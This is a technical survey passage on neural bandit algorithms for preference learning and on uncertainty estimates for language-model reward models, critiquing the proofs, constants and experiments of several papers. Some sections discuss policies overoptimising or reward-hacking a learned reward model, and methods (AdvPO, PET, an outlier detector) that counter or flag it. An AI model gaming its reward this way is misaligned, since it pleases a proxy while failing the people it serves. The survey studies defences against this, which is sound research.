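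Data splitting reduces the regret bound from order D√T to order √(DT). For ReLU networks, this bound grows only slightly more slowly than T, at a rate of T^0.975 with 20 input coordinates. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on average regret per round is then 0.79 after 10,000 rounds and falls to 0.1 only after 10⁴⁰. Smoother activation functions improve the rate, which approaches √T as they become infinitely smooth.

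Such algorithms perform poorly in practice, which Salgia and colleagues attribute to excessive exploration. They therefore designed NeuralGCB, which also splits the data but more often picks actions that already look good. It had the lowest regret in their experiments, which ran for 2,000 rounds with networks of 20 to 80 units. Unlike Zhou and colleagues, they set the exploration parameter with each algorithm's formula instead of tuning it directly, although they had to supply a value for S.

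### Sampling instead of optimism

*Neural Thompson Sampling* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduces NeuralTS, which draws a random score for each action and picks the action with the highest score. Each score is drawn from a normal distribution centred on the network's prediction, with a standard deviation proportional to the norm of the gradient under the inverse design matrix. The regret bound has the same order as NeuralUCB's, d̃√T, but the required network width grows like T¹³. For 10,000 rounds and two layers, the required width is about 6 × 10⁶⁵ units, again ignoring the constant.

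The experiments used 100 units and a diagonal matrix. The factor that scales the standard deviation was at most 0.1, but the theorem's formula gives at least 20 for R = 1 and D = 398. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference in network size to the limits of current NTK theory.

NeuralTS was among the best methods on all six datasets. It outperformed NeuralUCB most clearly when rewards arrived in batches, with regret that rose much less as the delay increased. Between updates, NeuralUCB always makes the same choice for the same inputs, while NeuralTS continues to vary its choice through random draws. A team that sends outputs to human judges in batches faces a similar delay.

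An ensemble avoids the need for the large matrix. The learner trains several networks on different random subsets of the data, and in each round it picks one at random and takes the action with the highest predicted reward. The networks' predictions agree where the data determine the reward and tend to differ elsewhere, so this procedure approximates Thompson sampling. Zhou and colleagues tested a version with ten networks, which came close to NeuralUCB on some datasets but required more computation. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues proved a regret bound for it.

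### Exploring with the last layer only

*Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2020) applies the linear method to the output of the last hidden layer, which has only d numbers. The design matrix is then d × d, which makes the method practical for very large networks. The paper's algorithm, Neural-LinUCB, updates the last layer after every round and retrains the rest of the network periodically.

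The usual linear radius covers the error in the last layer but not the error in the features. The regret bound therefore has an additional term of order T·m^(−1/6), multiplied by a measure of how badly the network fits the true reward. If that measure stays bounded, a width m of order T³ reduces the term to order √T. For 10,000 rounds, that width is on the order of 10¹² units, far fewer than NeuralUCB requires. But another condition in the proof requires a width proportional to H¹⁸, where H is now the number of rounds between retrainings. The experiments used a width of 2,000 and H = 100, which makes the H¹⁸ factor alone 10³⁶.

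In those experiments, Neural-LinUCB had lower regret than NeuralUCB on all three datasets. It was also faster, taking 783 seconds on one dataset where NeuralUCB took 19,028, and running about 2.6 and 3.5 times as fast on the other two. However, NeuralUCB used a diagonal approximation of its matrix, which Xu and colleagues suggest made its exploration less accurate. The difference in regret may therefore be due to this approximation as much as to the choice of layers.

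### Lower bounds for fixed data

Nguyen-Tang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Neural Contextual Bandits*, adapt the pessimistic rule to fixed datasets. Their algorithm, NeuraLCB, goes through the data once and updates the network after each observation. The stated bound on the expected shortfall after n observations is of order κ√(d̃/n), where κ limits how much more often the best policy picks an action than the data-collecting policy did. As with the linear pessimistic rule, the data need to cover only the best policy, and here the data-collecting policy may also adapt to earlier rewards.

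The radius in the theorem is too small to support this result. It contains a factor of 1/√m but neither the noise level nor a log-determinant, so the penalty for uncertainty disappears as the network gets wider. Before training, the network predicts 0 for every input, while true rewards can be as high as 1, so an interval of almost zero width cannot be valid. The cause seems to be a scaling error. The distance between the weight vectors shrinks like 1/√m, and the growth of the gradient should compensate, but the formula removes that growth by dividing the gradient by √m. Without the extra factor, the radius is valid but too large to be useful. For n = 10,000, K = 4, L = 2, λ = 1 and λ₀ = 0.01, it is about 300,000, ignoring a constant.

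The experiments used a tuned constant instead, with networks of 20 or 100 units and a diagonal matrix. On the real datasets, NeuraLCB clearly outperformed an identically trained network that ignored uncertainty, but the two were about equal on one of the synthetic reward functions. A gradient-based penalty can therefore improve decisions even when no theorem supports its size, but the probability that its lower limits are correct is unknown.

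## Training the network on comparisons

Training a whole network on preference data requires replacing the linear reward with a neural network and learning from choices instead of grades. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) combines these two extensions in a dueling bandit with K responses to each prompt and choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

### The loss, the features and the bound

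The network is trained to minimise

−(1/m) Σ log σ(score of the preferred response − score of the other) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where m is again the width and θ₀ the starting weights. The feature vector of a pair is z = [g(x₁) − g(x₂)]/√m, the difference between the two gradients at θ₀, and the design matrix is V = (λ/γ)I + Σ zzᵀ. Because the gradients are taken at θ₀, the labels affect V only through the choice of pairs, as in the linear case.

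Theorem 1 covers every pair of responses to the same prompt that the learner could have compared during the run. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the predicted reward difference is at most β√(zᵀV⁻¹z), plus a term that vanishes as the network gets wider. The radius is

β = (1/γ)√(D + 2 log(1/δ)) + S√(λ/γ) + 1.

S bounds the norm of the true reward function, as in NeuralUCB. D is log det(I + (γ/λ)H′), where H′ is the sum of zzᵀ over all available pairs. Verma and colleagues expect D to be larger than the log-determinant for single responses, because there are more pairs than responses. But the sum over the pairs in a round is at most K times the sum over the responses, and D also contains the factor γ. So for a wide network and the same λ, D can be larger only if Kγ exceeds 1. With five responses and rewards between −1 and 1, Kγ is about 0.52.

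### Inherited and new steps in the proof

The exact representation of the true rewards on the list of inputs and the near-linearity of the network around θ₀ both come directly from wide-network theory. Near-linearity, however, requires a new limit on how far the weights move. An untrained network gives every response a score of 0, so each comparison starts with a loss of log 2. This keeps the weights within √(2 log 2 · t/(mλ)) of θ₀, a limit about 18% larger than with squared error.

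The rest has to change because the logistic loss gives no formula for the trained weights:

1. At the trained weights, the gradient of the loss is zero. This links the errors in the predicted preference probabilities to the noise in the judges' choices.
2. The mean value theorem converts errors in probabilities into errors in weights, at the cost of a factor 1/γ.
3. Replacing the trained network by its linear approximation adds two error terms, which vanish with width.
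4. The remaining noise has mean zero and is bounded, so the self-normalised bound from the linear case applies.

Step 2 has a gap because it needs a slope of at least γ everywhere between the true and the fitted reward difference, but the paper defines γ from the true differences alone. Suppose the largest true difference is 2 and the network predicts 10 for that pair. The preference probability then changes by 0.12, whereas the inequality requires a change of at least 0.84. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the length of θ̂. Here only the penalty limits the fitted differences, so a user should calculate γ over a range that includes them. Step 1 also assumes that training reaches an exact stationary point, while the NeuralUCB theorem allows for incomplete training.

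The paper's stated required width is of order T¹⁴. For 10,000 rounds, two layers, λ = 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, that is about 10⁶⁸ units, ignoring a constant. Part of this requirement comes from an algebra mistake. Substituting the distance limit into the linearisation error gives a factor of (t/λ)^(2/3), but the paper has (t/λ)^(4/3). With the correct exponent, the required width falls to order T¹⁰, or about 10⁵² units.

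### Choosing the pair

The learner first picks the response with the highest predicted score. For the second, it picks the response with the largest sum of predicted score and the width of its difference from the first, so it computes only K − 1 widths per round.

Let h₁ and h₂ be the predicted scores of the two responses, and let w be the confidence width of their difference. The first response falls short of the best by at most h₂ − h₁ + w, because of how the second was chosen. The second is worse than the first by at most h₁ − h₂ + w. Since h₁ is at least h₂, the average shortfall of the two is at most 3w/2. The pair is added to the data, so the elliptical potential lemma bounds the total shortfall. If the rule picks the same response twice, w is zero and that response is the best one, up to the linearisation error, provided the confidence bound holds.

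For fixed S and λ, the regret is of order D√T/γ. A Thompson sampling version, which draws a random score for each candidate second response, has the same rate up to logarithmic factors.

The bound can be uninformative for the same reason as NeuralUCB's. With T = 10,000, K = 4, λ = S = 1, λ₀ = 0.01 and rewards between −1 and 1, the regret bound is at least 270,000, although regret cannot exceed 20,000. For two responses that no judge has seen, the width is at least 2.45, while the largest possible reward difference is 2. The proof uses a noise level of 1 where ½ would be enough, and correcting this lowers the minimum width to about 1.3. Verma and colleagues propose Theorem 1 as a measure of how accurate a reward model is in RLHF, but in this example it would give very little information about new responses.

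### Reducing the cost of lopsided choices

Bae and Lee (2026), in *Neural Logistic Bandits*, reduce the factor 1/γ to 1/√γ. (They write κ for 1/γ, whereas Verma and colleagues write κ for γ.) Faury and colleagues had already done this for linear rewards, but their tail bound contains the number of features, which for a network is the number of weights.

The new tail bound replaces that number with a log-determinant. Let s be the accumulated noise, H the slope-weighted design matrix and N a limit on the length of the feature vectors. With probability at least 1 − δ,

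√(sᵀH⁻¹s) ≤ 8√(log(det H/det λI) · log(4t²/δ)) + (4N/√λ) log(4t²/δ).

The proof tracks one number, the self-normalised error, from round to round instead of a whole vector. It then applies Freedman's inequality, which bounds a sum of mean-zero steps using their total variance.

The resulting regret is of order S²d̃√(T/γ), where d̃ is the effective dimension. At a reward difference of 5, 1/γ is 150, so the factor that depends on γ falls from 150 to about 12. Going by the rates alone, reaching a given average regret would take 1/150 as many rounds.

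The constants cancel this gain at realistic sizes. For t = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the new tail bound multiplies the square root of the log-determinant by 38. The older argument multiplies it by 1/√γ, which is about 12 when 1/γ = 150. The new bound is smaller only if 1/γ is above roughly 1,460, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 7.3. The factor S² also reduces the gain. Bae and Lee prove their result for yes-or-no labels on single responses, where 1/γ = 150 means that some reward is about 5 or −5. For a two-layer network, S is then at least 5, so S² is at least 25. The new bound does improve on the older one for very large reward ranges, because 1/√γ grows exponentially with the range while the minimum of S² grows only quadratically. The analysis also allows for fitted values outside the assumed range.

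A second algorithm weights each observation by the slope that the network predicts. The leading term of its regret is S²d̃√(s̄T), where s̄ is the average slope at the best action, but the regret also includes a term of order S⁴d̃²/γ. With 1/γ = 150 and S = 1, that term alone exceeds 10,000 once d̃ reaches 9. This is more than the maximum possible regret over 10,000 rounds, because regret here is measured in probabilities. Bae and Lee say that the first algorithm's rate extends to comparisons, but they don't claim this for the second.

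### Exploring with the last layer

*Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Oh, Park and Paik, 2025) builds the design matrix from the d outputs of the last hidden layer, as Neural-LinUCB does for grades. The paper's method, NVLDB, assumes that the true reward is linear in some d features of the input and that the network's misfit stays bounded. The proof first shows that the length of the last-layer weights is at most of order √t, then uses the network's width to replace this bound with one that does not grow with t. The required width is of order T⁶ for T rounds, or 10²⁴ units for 10,000 rounds.

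The variance-aware version divides each comparison's loss by the estimated variance of the choice. Its stated regret is of order d√(Σσₜ²) + √(dT), where σₜ² is the true variance in round t. The weighting gains little under the Bradley–Terry model, where the variance equals the slope of the logistic function. Rewards between −1 and 1 keep the variance between 0.105 and 0.25, so the leading term falls by at most 35%. A successful learner also eventually compares nearly equal responses, for which the variance is highest.

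The weighting can make the estimate worse, because it gives more weight to comparisons where one option is much more likely to be chosen. With one feature and equal numbers of comparisons at reward differences of 1 and 5, full weighting roughly doubles the variance of the estimated weight. If the model is correct, no weighting scheme is more accurate than ordinary maximum likelihood in large samples.

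### Active collection

In *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the learner also chooses the prompt. The algorithm, Neural-ADB, takes the prompt containing the pair of responses with the widest confidence interval, then picks two responses by the same rule as before. Verma, Lin and colleagues state that the shortfall on the worst prompt falls like √(d̃/T), an improvement on the d̃/√T of earlier methods.

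The proof does not support this. It derives a 1/√T decrease in all norms from the condition that the second-moment matrix of the selected features is bounded *above* by a matrix with a positive smallest eigenvalue. A learner that selects the same pair every time can satisfy this condition, yet the norm in every direction perpendicular to that pair's feature vector stays the same. A lower bound on the second-moment matrix would fix the argument when there are few features. But here there are as many features as weights, so the smallest eigenvalue is at most the squared feature length divided by the number of weights. Since the theory needs far more weights than comparisons, the guaranteed growth in coverage is negligible. Labelling the widest pair itself would be safer, because for a fixed pool the argument from the linear case then gives a rate of d̃/(γ√T).

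### Delayed labels

*Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) considers labels that arrive after a random delay and are lost if they take more than M rounds. The probability ρ that a label arrives in time must be known. The paper's algorithm, NDB-DF, counts a missing label as a vote against the first response and compensates by multiplying each recorded win for the first response by 1/ρ.

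This correction is right on average but noisy. If judges prefer the first response 90% of the time and half the labels are lost, the estimated preference probability has 5.5 times the variance it would have if the developer dropped the missing comparisons. The analysis assumes that delays are unrelated to the judges' choices, and in that case dropping the comparisons causes no bias. The simplified regret bound is multiplied by M. This factor looks too pessimistic, because at most about M labels are pending at any time and their effect enters the radius as a separate term.

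### The rates side by side

In the table, γ is always the smallest slope, d̃ is the effective dimension, and logarithms are omitted. The rates for NVLDB and Neural-ADB include a factor of 1/γ that the papers treat as a constant.

| Method | Labels | Quantity bounded | Stated rate | Added assumption or problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeuralUCB | Grades | Regret in reward | d̃√T | Reference case |
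| NDB-UCB and NDB-TS (Verma, Dai and colleagues) | Comparisons | Regret in reward | d̃√T/γ | γ must cover fitted differences |
| NeuralLog-UCB-1 (Bae and Lee) | Yes or no | Regret in probability | S²d̃√(T/γ) | Extension to comparisons stated only |
| NeuralLog-UCB-2 (Bae and Lee) | Yes or no | Regret in probability | S²d̃√(s̄T) + S⁴d̃²/γ | Large second term |
| NVLDB | Comparisons | Regret in reward | [d√(Σσₜ²) + √(dT)]/γ | Reward linear in d features, bounded misfit |
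| Neural-ADB | Comparisons | Shortfall on worst prompt | √(d̃/T)/γ | Proof fails for wide networks |
| NDB-DF | Delayed comparisons | Regret in reward | Md̃√T/(ργ) | Known arrival probability ρ |

### The experiments

The tests of the original method used five input coordinates, five responses per round and a network with two hidden layers of 50 units, or about 2,800 weights. The neural versions had lower regret than three linear algorithms (LinDB-UCB, LinDB-TS and CoLSTIM). These baselines were easy to beat because the true rewards, 10(xᵀθ)² and cos(3xᵀθ), don't change when x changes sign, and the inputs were spread symmetrically around zero, so no linear function correlates with either reward. The first reward also averages about 5.6, although the theorem assumes a maximum of 1.

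Bae and Lee used 20 coordinates, five actions, a two-layer network of width 20 and 2,000 rounds. They compared their two algorithms with two linear logistic methods and the single-response version of the algorithm by Verma and colleagues. Their second algorithm did best on both the synthetic rewards and the three classification datasets. They set 1/γ to 10 for every method that needed it. But for one of the rewards, 20cos(xᵀθ), 1/γ is about 485 million, because the reward is close to 20 when xᵀθ is near zero.

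In tests with five coordinates, five responses and a network of depth 3 and width 100, NVLDB beat two linear methods and the original neural method. In a longer run with 100 coordinates and 10,000 rounds, one variant's regret still averaged 6.05 per round, three times the maximum that the theorem's assumptions allow. On a dataset where the better option always won, variance weighting reduced regret after 200 rounds from 0.199 to 0.017. But this dataset violates the assumption of a positive minimum slope because its choices have no noise.

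Neural-ADB had a smaller worst-case shortfall than random selection and earlier active methods, including neural versions of those methods, on two of three synthetic rewards. These tests used 20 coordinates, ten responses and two hidden layers of 50 units. Wang and colleagues tested NDB-DF with delayed labels on a problem with 20 coordinates and 20 options, and on 29 prompt-writing tasks with 500 candidate prompts each. NDB-DF had lower regret than methods that dropped missing labels or filled them in with the model's predictions. The variance calculation does not explain this advantage. It may arise because counting pending labels against the first response, which is the current favourite, makes the learner explore more.

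The test closest to reward-model training is in an appendix to *Neural Dueling Bandits*. ChatGPT wrote 50 responses to each prompt, a frozen text encoder turned each prompt and response into a feature vector, and an existing reward model simulated the judge. NDB-UCB selected responses with higher rewards than linear or random selection did. But the trained network was small, used fixed features, and only had to choose from a list. Training all the layers of an 8-billion-parameter model this way would require a design matrix with 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, and the policy would write responses that were not on any list fixed in advance. The experiments in all five papers measured the quality of the choices, but none reported how often the intervals contained the true reward difference, which was known in the simulations.

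## Estimating uncertainty in language-model reward models

For a reward model with 7 billion weights, the full design matrix in the neural-network bounds has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries and would take up roughly 200 million terabytes. The last hidden layer of such a model typically has 4,096 outputs, so a design matrix for that layer has only about 17 million entries and takes up 67 megabytes. Methods for language models therefore either compute a confidence width from the last layer or use another measure of uncertainty.

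### The last-layer width

A developer with a trained reward model and its preference data can compute the width in five steps:

1. Run each response in the data through the reward model and store its final hidden state.
2. For each comparison, subtract one response's hidden state from the other's to get the feature difference x.
3. Add up xxᵀ over all comparisons, add λI to get V, and invert V once.
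4. Choose the radius β.
5. For a new response, subtract the hidden state of a reference response to the same prompt and compute β√(xᵀV⁻¹x).

The last step takes about 17 million multiplications. A model with 7 billion weights needs about 7 billion to process one token (a word or part of a word), so calculating the width adds almost no computation to scoring a response.

The linear theorem fails at step 1 if the developer trained the whole network, because the features then depend on the same labels as the final weights. In an extreme case, the labels are coin flips and the network memorises them, producing a feature that is higher by 1 for the preferred response in each of 10,000 comparisons. If rewards can differ by at most 1, the fitted weight is 1. For a new pair that differs by 1 in this feature, the model then estimates a reward difference of 1, and the linear formula gives a width of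 about 0.16, although the true difference is 0. One remedy is to train the network on half the comparisons, freeze it, and use the other half to refit the last layer and build V. The features then don't depend on the second half's labels, but the theorem still requires the true reward to be linear in these features.

Step 4 is the other problem. With 4,096 fixed features and reward differences of up to 1, the calculation behind the earlier table of widths gives a radius of about 330. After 100,000 comparisons, the width at an average pair is about 68, even though the error can't exceed 2. Reducing the width to 1 would take about 460 million comparisons. For a single reward difference chosen in advance, the large-sample 95% interval is only about ±0.8 if the compared responses are evenly matched, but its 95% guarantee does not apply to responses found by optimisation. In practice, developers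 tune β, so it no longer corresponds to a known failure probability.

### Optimising against the worst case

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) introduced AdvPO, an early method that uses a last-layer width in policy training, in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. AdvPO applies the pessimistic rule for fixed datasets to last-layer features and adds a KL penalty. It takes the worst case over a confidence region with radius b and design matrix M, and uses the average features of a set of reference responses as the vector v.

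Earlier methods subtracted a separate penalty from the score of every response. AdvPO is less pessimistic because the norm of an average is never larger than the average of the norms. Suppose a policy alternates between two responses that differ from the reference by (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the data contain nothing about the second feature. With b = λ = 1, the separate penalties average 1, while AdvPO's penalty is 0. Any error in the second weight raises one response's score by as much as it lowers the other's, so the error cancels in the policy's average reward. Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO's penalty is never larger for the same b. A smaller penalty does not guarantee a better policy, since a developer could also shrink the separate penalties by lowering their coefficient.

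AdvPO's matrix M sums over single responses, while the matrix V in step 2 above sums over differences between responses. In the earlier example, judges compare a response with features (1, 1) to one with (1, 0), so their choices give no information about the first weight. After 10,000 such comparisons with λ = 1, the norm of (1, 0) is still 1 under V, but it is 0.01 under M. The proof of AdvPO's confidence region relies on an inequality that fails here, because changing the first weight does not change any predicted preference. Subtracting reference responses solves this problem for features that depend only on the prompt, but not for response length if judges compared only answers of equal length.

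The theorem also assumes an infinitely wide network and includes a constant error that the method drops. Zhang and colleagues chose b² from 1, 5, 10 and 15, partly based on the reward on validation prompts. The largest choice gives b ≈ 3.9, which happens to match the large-sample 95% multiplier for one fixed difference between evenly matched responses. That value is far below the 330 that would cover every response at once.

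In the first experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a 13-billion-parameter "gold" model to label the data for a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and flipped 30% of the labels. They then trained policies with PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, without a KL penalty. The width generally grew with the gap between the learned and gold rewards. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked this gap less well, particularly on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. Using five such models did not fix the problem. The gold reward eventually fell under ordinary PPO but stayed high under AdvPO.

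The second experiment used real human preferences. GPT-4 compared the final responses in both orders, and three people voted whenever its answers were inconsistent or tied. The table gives AdvPO's wins and losses as percentages of 200 prompts from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues and 100 from TL;DR. The rest are ties.

| Opponent | Anthropic dialogues | TL;DR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 31 to 20 | 75 to 18 |
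| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 to 25 | 55 to 39 |
| Last-layer width, separate penalties | 36 to 24.5 | 67 to 30 |
| Ensemble of three 3B models, separate penalties | 43 to 30.5 | 77 to 20 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 to 30.5 | 74 to 17 |

Much of the gain on TL;DR appears to come from the reference responses. The comparison with PPO with reference responses best isolates the effect of pessimism. If the two policies were equally good, gaps as large as those observed there would occur about 7% of the time on the dialogues and 12% on TL;DR. The choice of checkpoint may also have favoured AdvPO. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest learned reward, which is likely to select an overoptimised policy. For AdvPO, they also required that uncertainty had stopped rising.

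### Ensembles and Bayesian adapters

Other methods differ in what they cost and in what their uncertainty means.

| Method | Main extra cost | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last-layer width | One matrix | Shortage of comparisons along each feature direction |
| Ensemble of full models | Training, storing and running every model | Disagreement between training runs |
| Ensemble of heads on one model | Very little | Disagreement between heads that share features |
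| Bayesian adapter | Curvature estimate, plus a gradient for each response | Spread of plausible adapter weights |
| Learned pessimistic reward | A second round of reward training | No interval, since the score itself is lower |
| Prediction-error penalty | A small second network | How unusual a response looks |

An ensemble interval is usually the members' mean score plus or minus a multiple of the scores' standard deviation. It does not account for errors that all members share. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) separates the reducible error of next-word prediction into a part that shows up as disagreement among ensemble members and a part that does not. The share that shows up as disagreement grows with scale. This is encouraging for large models, but the paper does not study reward models.

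Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, shrank an ensemble from about 90 gigabytes to 9 by attaching ten linear heads, with 20,480 weights in total, to one frozen 2-billion-parameter model. The variance of the heads' scores for preferred responses averaged more than 4 on each of four test sets. Part of this spread may be meaningless, because comparisons don't determine the overall level of each head's scores, but the heads also disagreed about differences between responses. Because the features are fixed and the heads are linear, the training loss is convex, so fully trained heads would agree wherever the comparisons determine the weights. The spread therefore depends partly on when training stops.

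Banerjee and Gopalan then trained 40 GPT-2 policies to continue film reviews, using a KL penalty that grew with the ensemble's uncertainty. They compared these with policies from ordinary PPO, matched for average KL divergence. Scored by an 8-billion-parameter reward model, the uncertainty-aware policies averaged 0.22 with a variance of 0.012, the PPO policies averaged 0.34 with a variance of 0.06, and the starting model scored 0.19. Banerjee and Gopalan had proved, in a simplified setting, that their approach is less likely to end up below the starting policy. But if both sets of scores are roughly normal, about 39% of the uncertainty-aware policies fall below 0.19, compared with 27% of the PPO policies, because the lower variance doesn't make up for the smaller average gain.

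A Bayesian reward model replaces the single fitted weight vector with a probability distribution over weights. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns et al., 2024) does this for LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to a frozen network. It uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces the distribution with a Gaussian centered at its peak and matches the curvature there. The variance of a score is then gᵀH⁻¹g, where g is the score's gradient with respect to the adapter weights and H is the curvature matrix. This has the same form as the squared norm in the linear theory, but the resulting interval expresses belief given a prior and has no guaranteed failure probability.

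In their test, a 70-million-parameter reward model chose the best of up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. A 7-billion-parameter model supplied the training labels and the true scores used for the final evaluation. When responses were selected by the smaller model's score alone, the true score eventually fell as the number of responses grew. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation or variance from each score gave considerably better results at large sample sizes. At smaller sample sizes, the variance may have worked slightly better than the standard deviation.

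Yang and colleagues also combined the method with ensembles, but their formula for the combined uncertainty treats the members as independent. Under this formula, five members that each have a standard deviation of 1 have a combined standard deviation of 0.45. But if all five learned from the same comparisons, adding members does not reduce the uncertainty caused by missing data. The formula also leaves out the disagreement between the members' mean scores.

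An ensemble can be used to encourage diversity as well as pessimism. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy to spread its responses over those that are best under different plausible reward functions. In tests with noisy judges and a 2-billion-parameter model solving maths problems, this method, ROSA, was more robust than both ordinary policy-gradient training and pessimistic training with an ensemble.

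### Lowering the score without an interval

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) trains the reward model itself to be pessimistic. Its method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and repeatedly picks the response that the model currently scores highest out of 64. It then trains the model to lower these responses' scores relative to those of responses from a reference policy, while still predicting the human choices accurately, so that a response keeps a high score only if the comparisons support it. Training requires many extra responses, but the finished model needs no more compute to score a response than the original did.

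The experiments used 1-billion-parameter models and the TL;DR summarization dataset, and a larger language model compared the policies' summaries with human ones. When PPO trained a policy without a KL penalty, the win rate collapsed to 7.2% with the ordinary reward model but was 40.8% with PET's. PPO with the ordinary reward model and a KL penalty reached 40.2%, so PET's final summaries were hardly better. PET's advantage was clearer on film reviews, where a sentiment model defined the true reward. PET scored 98.3, compared with 95.0 for DPO and 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty.

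The PET policy that won 40.8% had a KL divergence of 114 from the reference policy. For any policy, the coverage coefficient based on response probabilities is at least the exponential of this divergence, which here is more than 10⁴⁹. No useful guarantee based on that coefficient can explain the result, so the reward model must have generalised to responses unlike those in the data. Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee that measures coverage through the class of reward functions instead of response probabilities, but it applies to policies that pick the best of n samples. With n = 64, such a policy has a divergence of at most about 3.2 from the policy it samples from.

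Other methods penalise responses for being unusual. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) trains a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. The network tends to make larger errors on unfamiliar responses, so the method subtracts a multiple of the squared error from the reward. Training the network requires prompts and sampled responses but no human labels, and scoring a response takes about as much compute as running the reward model.

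They tested the method on a 3-billion-parameter language model, choosing the best of up to 512 answers. They trained the small network only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. MATH-500 contains harder maths problems, and BIG-Bench Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. Each cell gives the highest percentage accuracy for any number of answers, then the accuracy for 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
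| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard. However, the penalty alone beat the combination of penalty and reward on both unfamiliar datasets, so at least part of its benefit came from choosing typical answers, whatever their reward. In one example, it rejected a long, wrong answer that also ignored the required format. The penalty does not measure how wrong the reward could be, and more human labels would reduce it only if they changed the features. The versions of the network that reproduced the features most closely gave lower accuracy, which Yu and colleagues say is because they also reproduced the features of unusual responses. Their proof that the method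 improves on plain selection covers only a simplified linear setting.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measure how unusual a response is by its Mahalanobis distance, which is its distance from an average, scaled by the spread in each direction. Their reward model learns an internal representation meant to keep only the information that predicts preferences. They compute the average and spread from responses the language model gives before reinforcement learning. Across four language models and 15 datasets, they find that reward-hacked responses appear as outliers. They use the share of outliers as a warning sign during training.

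This distance has the same quadratic form as the linear norm, and Miao and colleagues prove that penalising it is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in the representation space. But its matrix is computed from the starting model's responses rather than the judges' comparisons, so a kind of response that the model often produced would look safe even if no judge had ever compared it.

### Comparing the estimates directly

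Most of these papers judge an uncertainty estimate by the policy it produces. *RewardUQ* (2026) instead compares the estimates themselves, for four methods:

- 20 small neural-network heads on a frozen language model, similar to the ensemble in ActiveUltraFeedback
- eight LoRA adapters, each with its own linear head
- a DPO-trained policy whose implied rewards vary as the method randomly switches off some of its features (dropout)
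- a Bayesian linear head, which is the last-layer width with V built from feature differences

The training sets were UltraFeedback, with about 62,000 comparisons, a Skywork dataset with 77,000, and the Tulu 3 mixture with 273,000. The evaluation used RewardBench, a public test of chat, safety and reasoning preferences. The starting models were general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that had already been trained on about 26 million comparisons. The adapters and the dropout method were run only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they require.

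*RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident if the two responses' reward intervals do not overlap. Its ranking score goes up for confident correct predictions and down for confident errors. Calibration error measures how far predicted preference probabilities are from observed frequencies, and bound error measures how far those frequencies fall outside the predicted limits.

The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads after training on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods with frozen features improved greatly when they started from a Skywork reward model. When all methods started from general-purpose models, the adapters and the dropout method did better than the two with frozen features. Starting from a reward model and freezing it also brings the linear head closer to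 the theory, because the features do not depend on the new labels if the old and new datasets do not overlap.

Increasing model size brought diminishing returns. Accuracy generally rose or levelled off, but confident errors fell more slowly than confident correct predictions rose. Calibration error typically stayed below 0.10 and the bound error below 0.04, though the bound error rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The 0.6-billion-parameter model mostly predicted probabilities near 50%, and was slightly overconfident when its predictions were further from 50%.

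These measures are weak tests of the widths. Suppose a method gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, 40 of them confidently, and makes four confident errors. Its ranking score is 0.37. If it reported zero width for every response, all its predictions would count as confident and its score would rise to 0.40. The bound error does not reliably detect this problem, because with zero widths it is half the ordinary calibration error. A well-calibrated model with no uncertainty estimate can therefore have a low bound error. So can a model that gives limits of 0% and 100% for every pair. The bound error also averages over groups of comparisons. If the upper limit is 70% for two equally common kinds of pair with true probabilities of 50% and 90%, the error is zero even though the limit is too low for half the pairs.

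*RewardUQ* set the multiplier β by hand, at 0.5 for the Bayesian linear head. To save computation, it also left the slope weights out of V, which at least halves the estimated standard error where data are plentiful. An interval computed directly for a reward difference would then extend at most a quarter of a standard error in each direction, and in large samples would contain the true value at most about 20% of the time. But *RewardUQ* computes an interval for each response separately and then combines the two, which can make the result too wide. In the example with features (1, 1) and (1, 0), after 10,000 comparisons and with λ = 1, the two separate norms add up to 2, while the norm of the difference is 0.01. Whether the final limits are too narrow or too wide therefore depends on how much the two responses have in common. *RewardUQ* also did not train policies on its reward models, so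 it did not test whether a better ranking score leads to better outputs.

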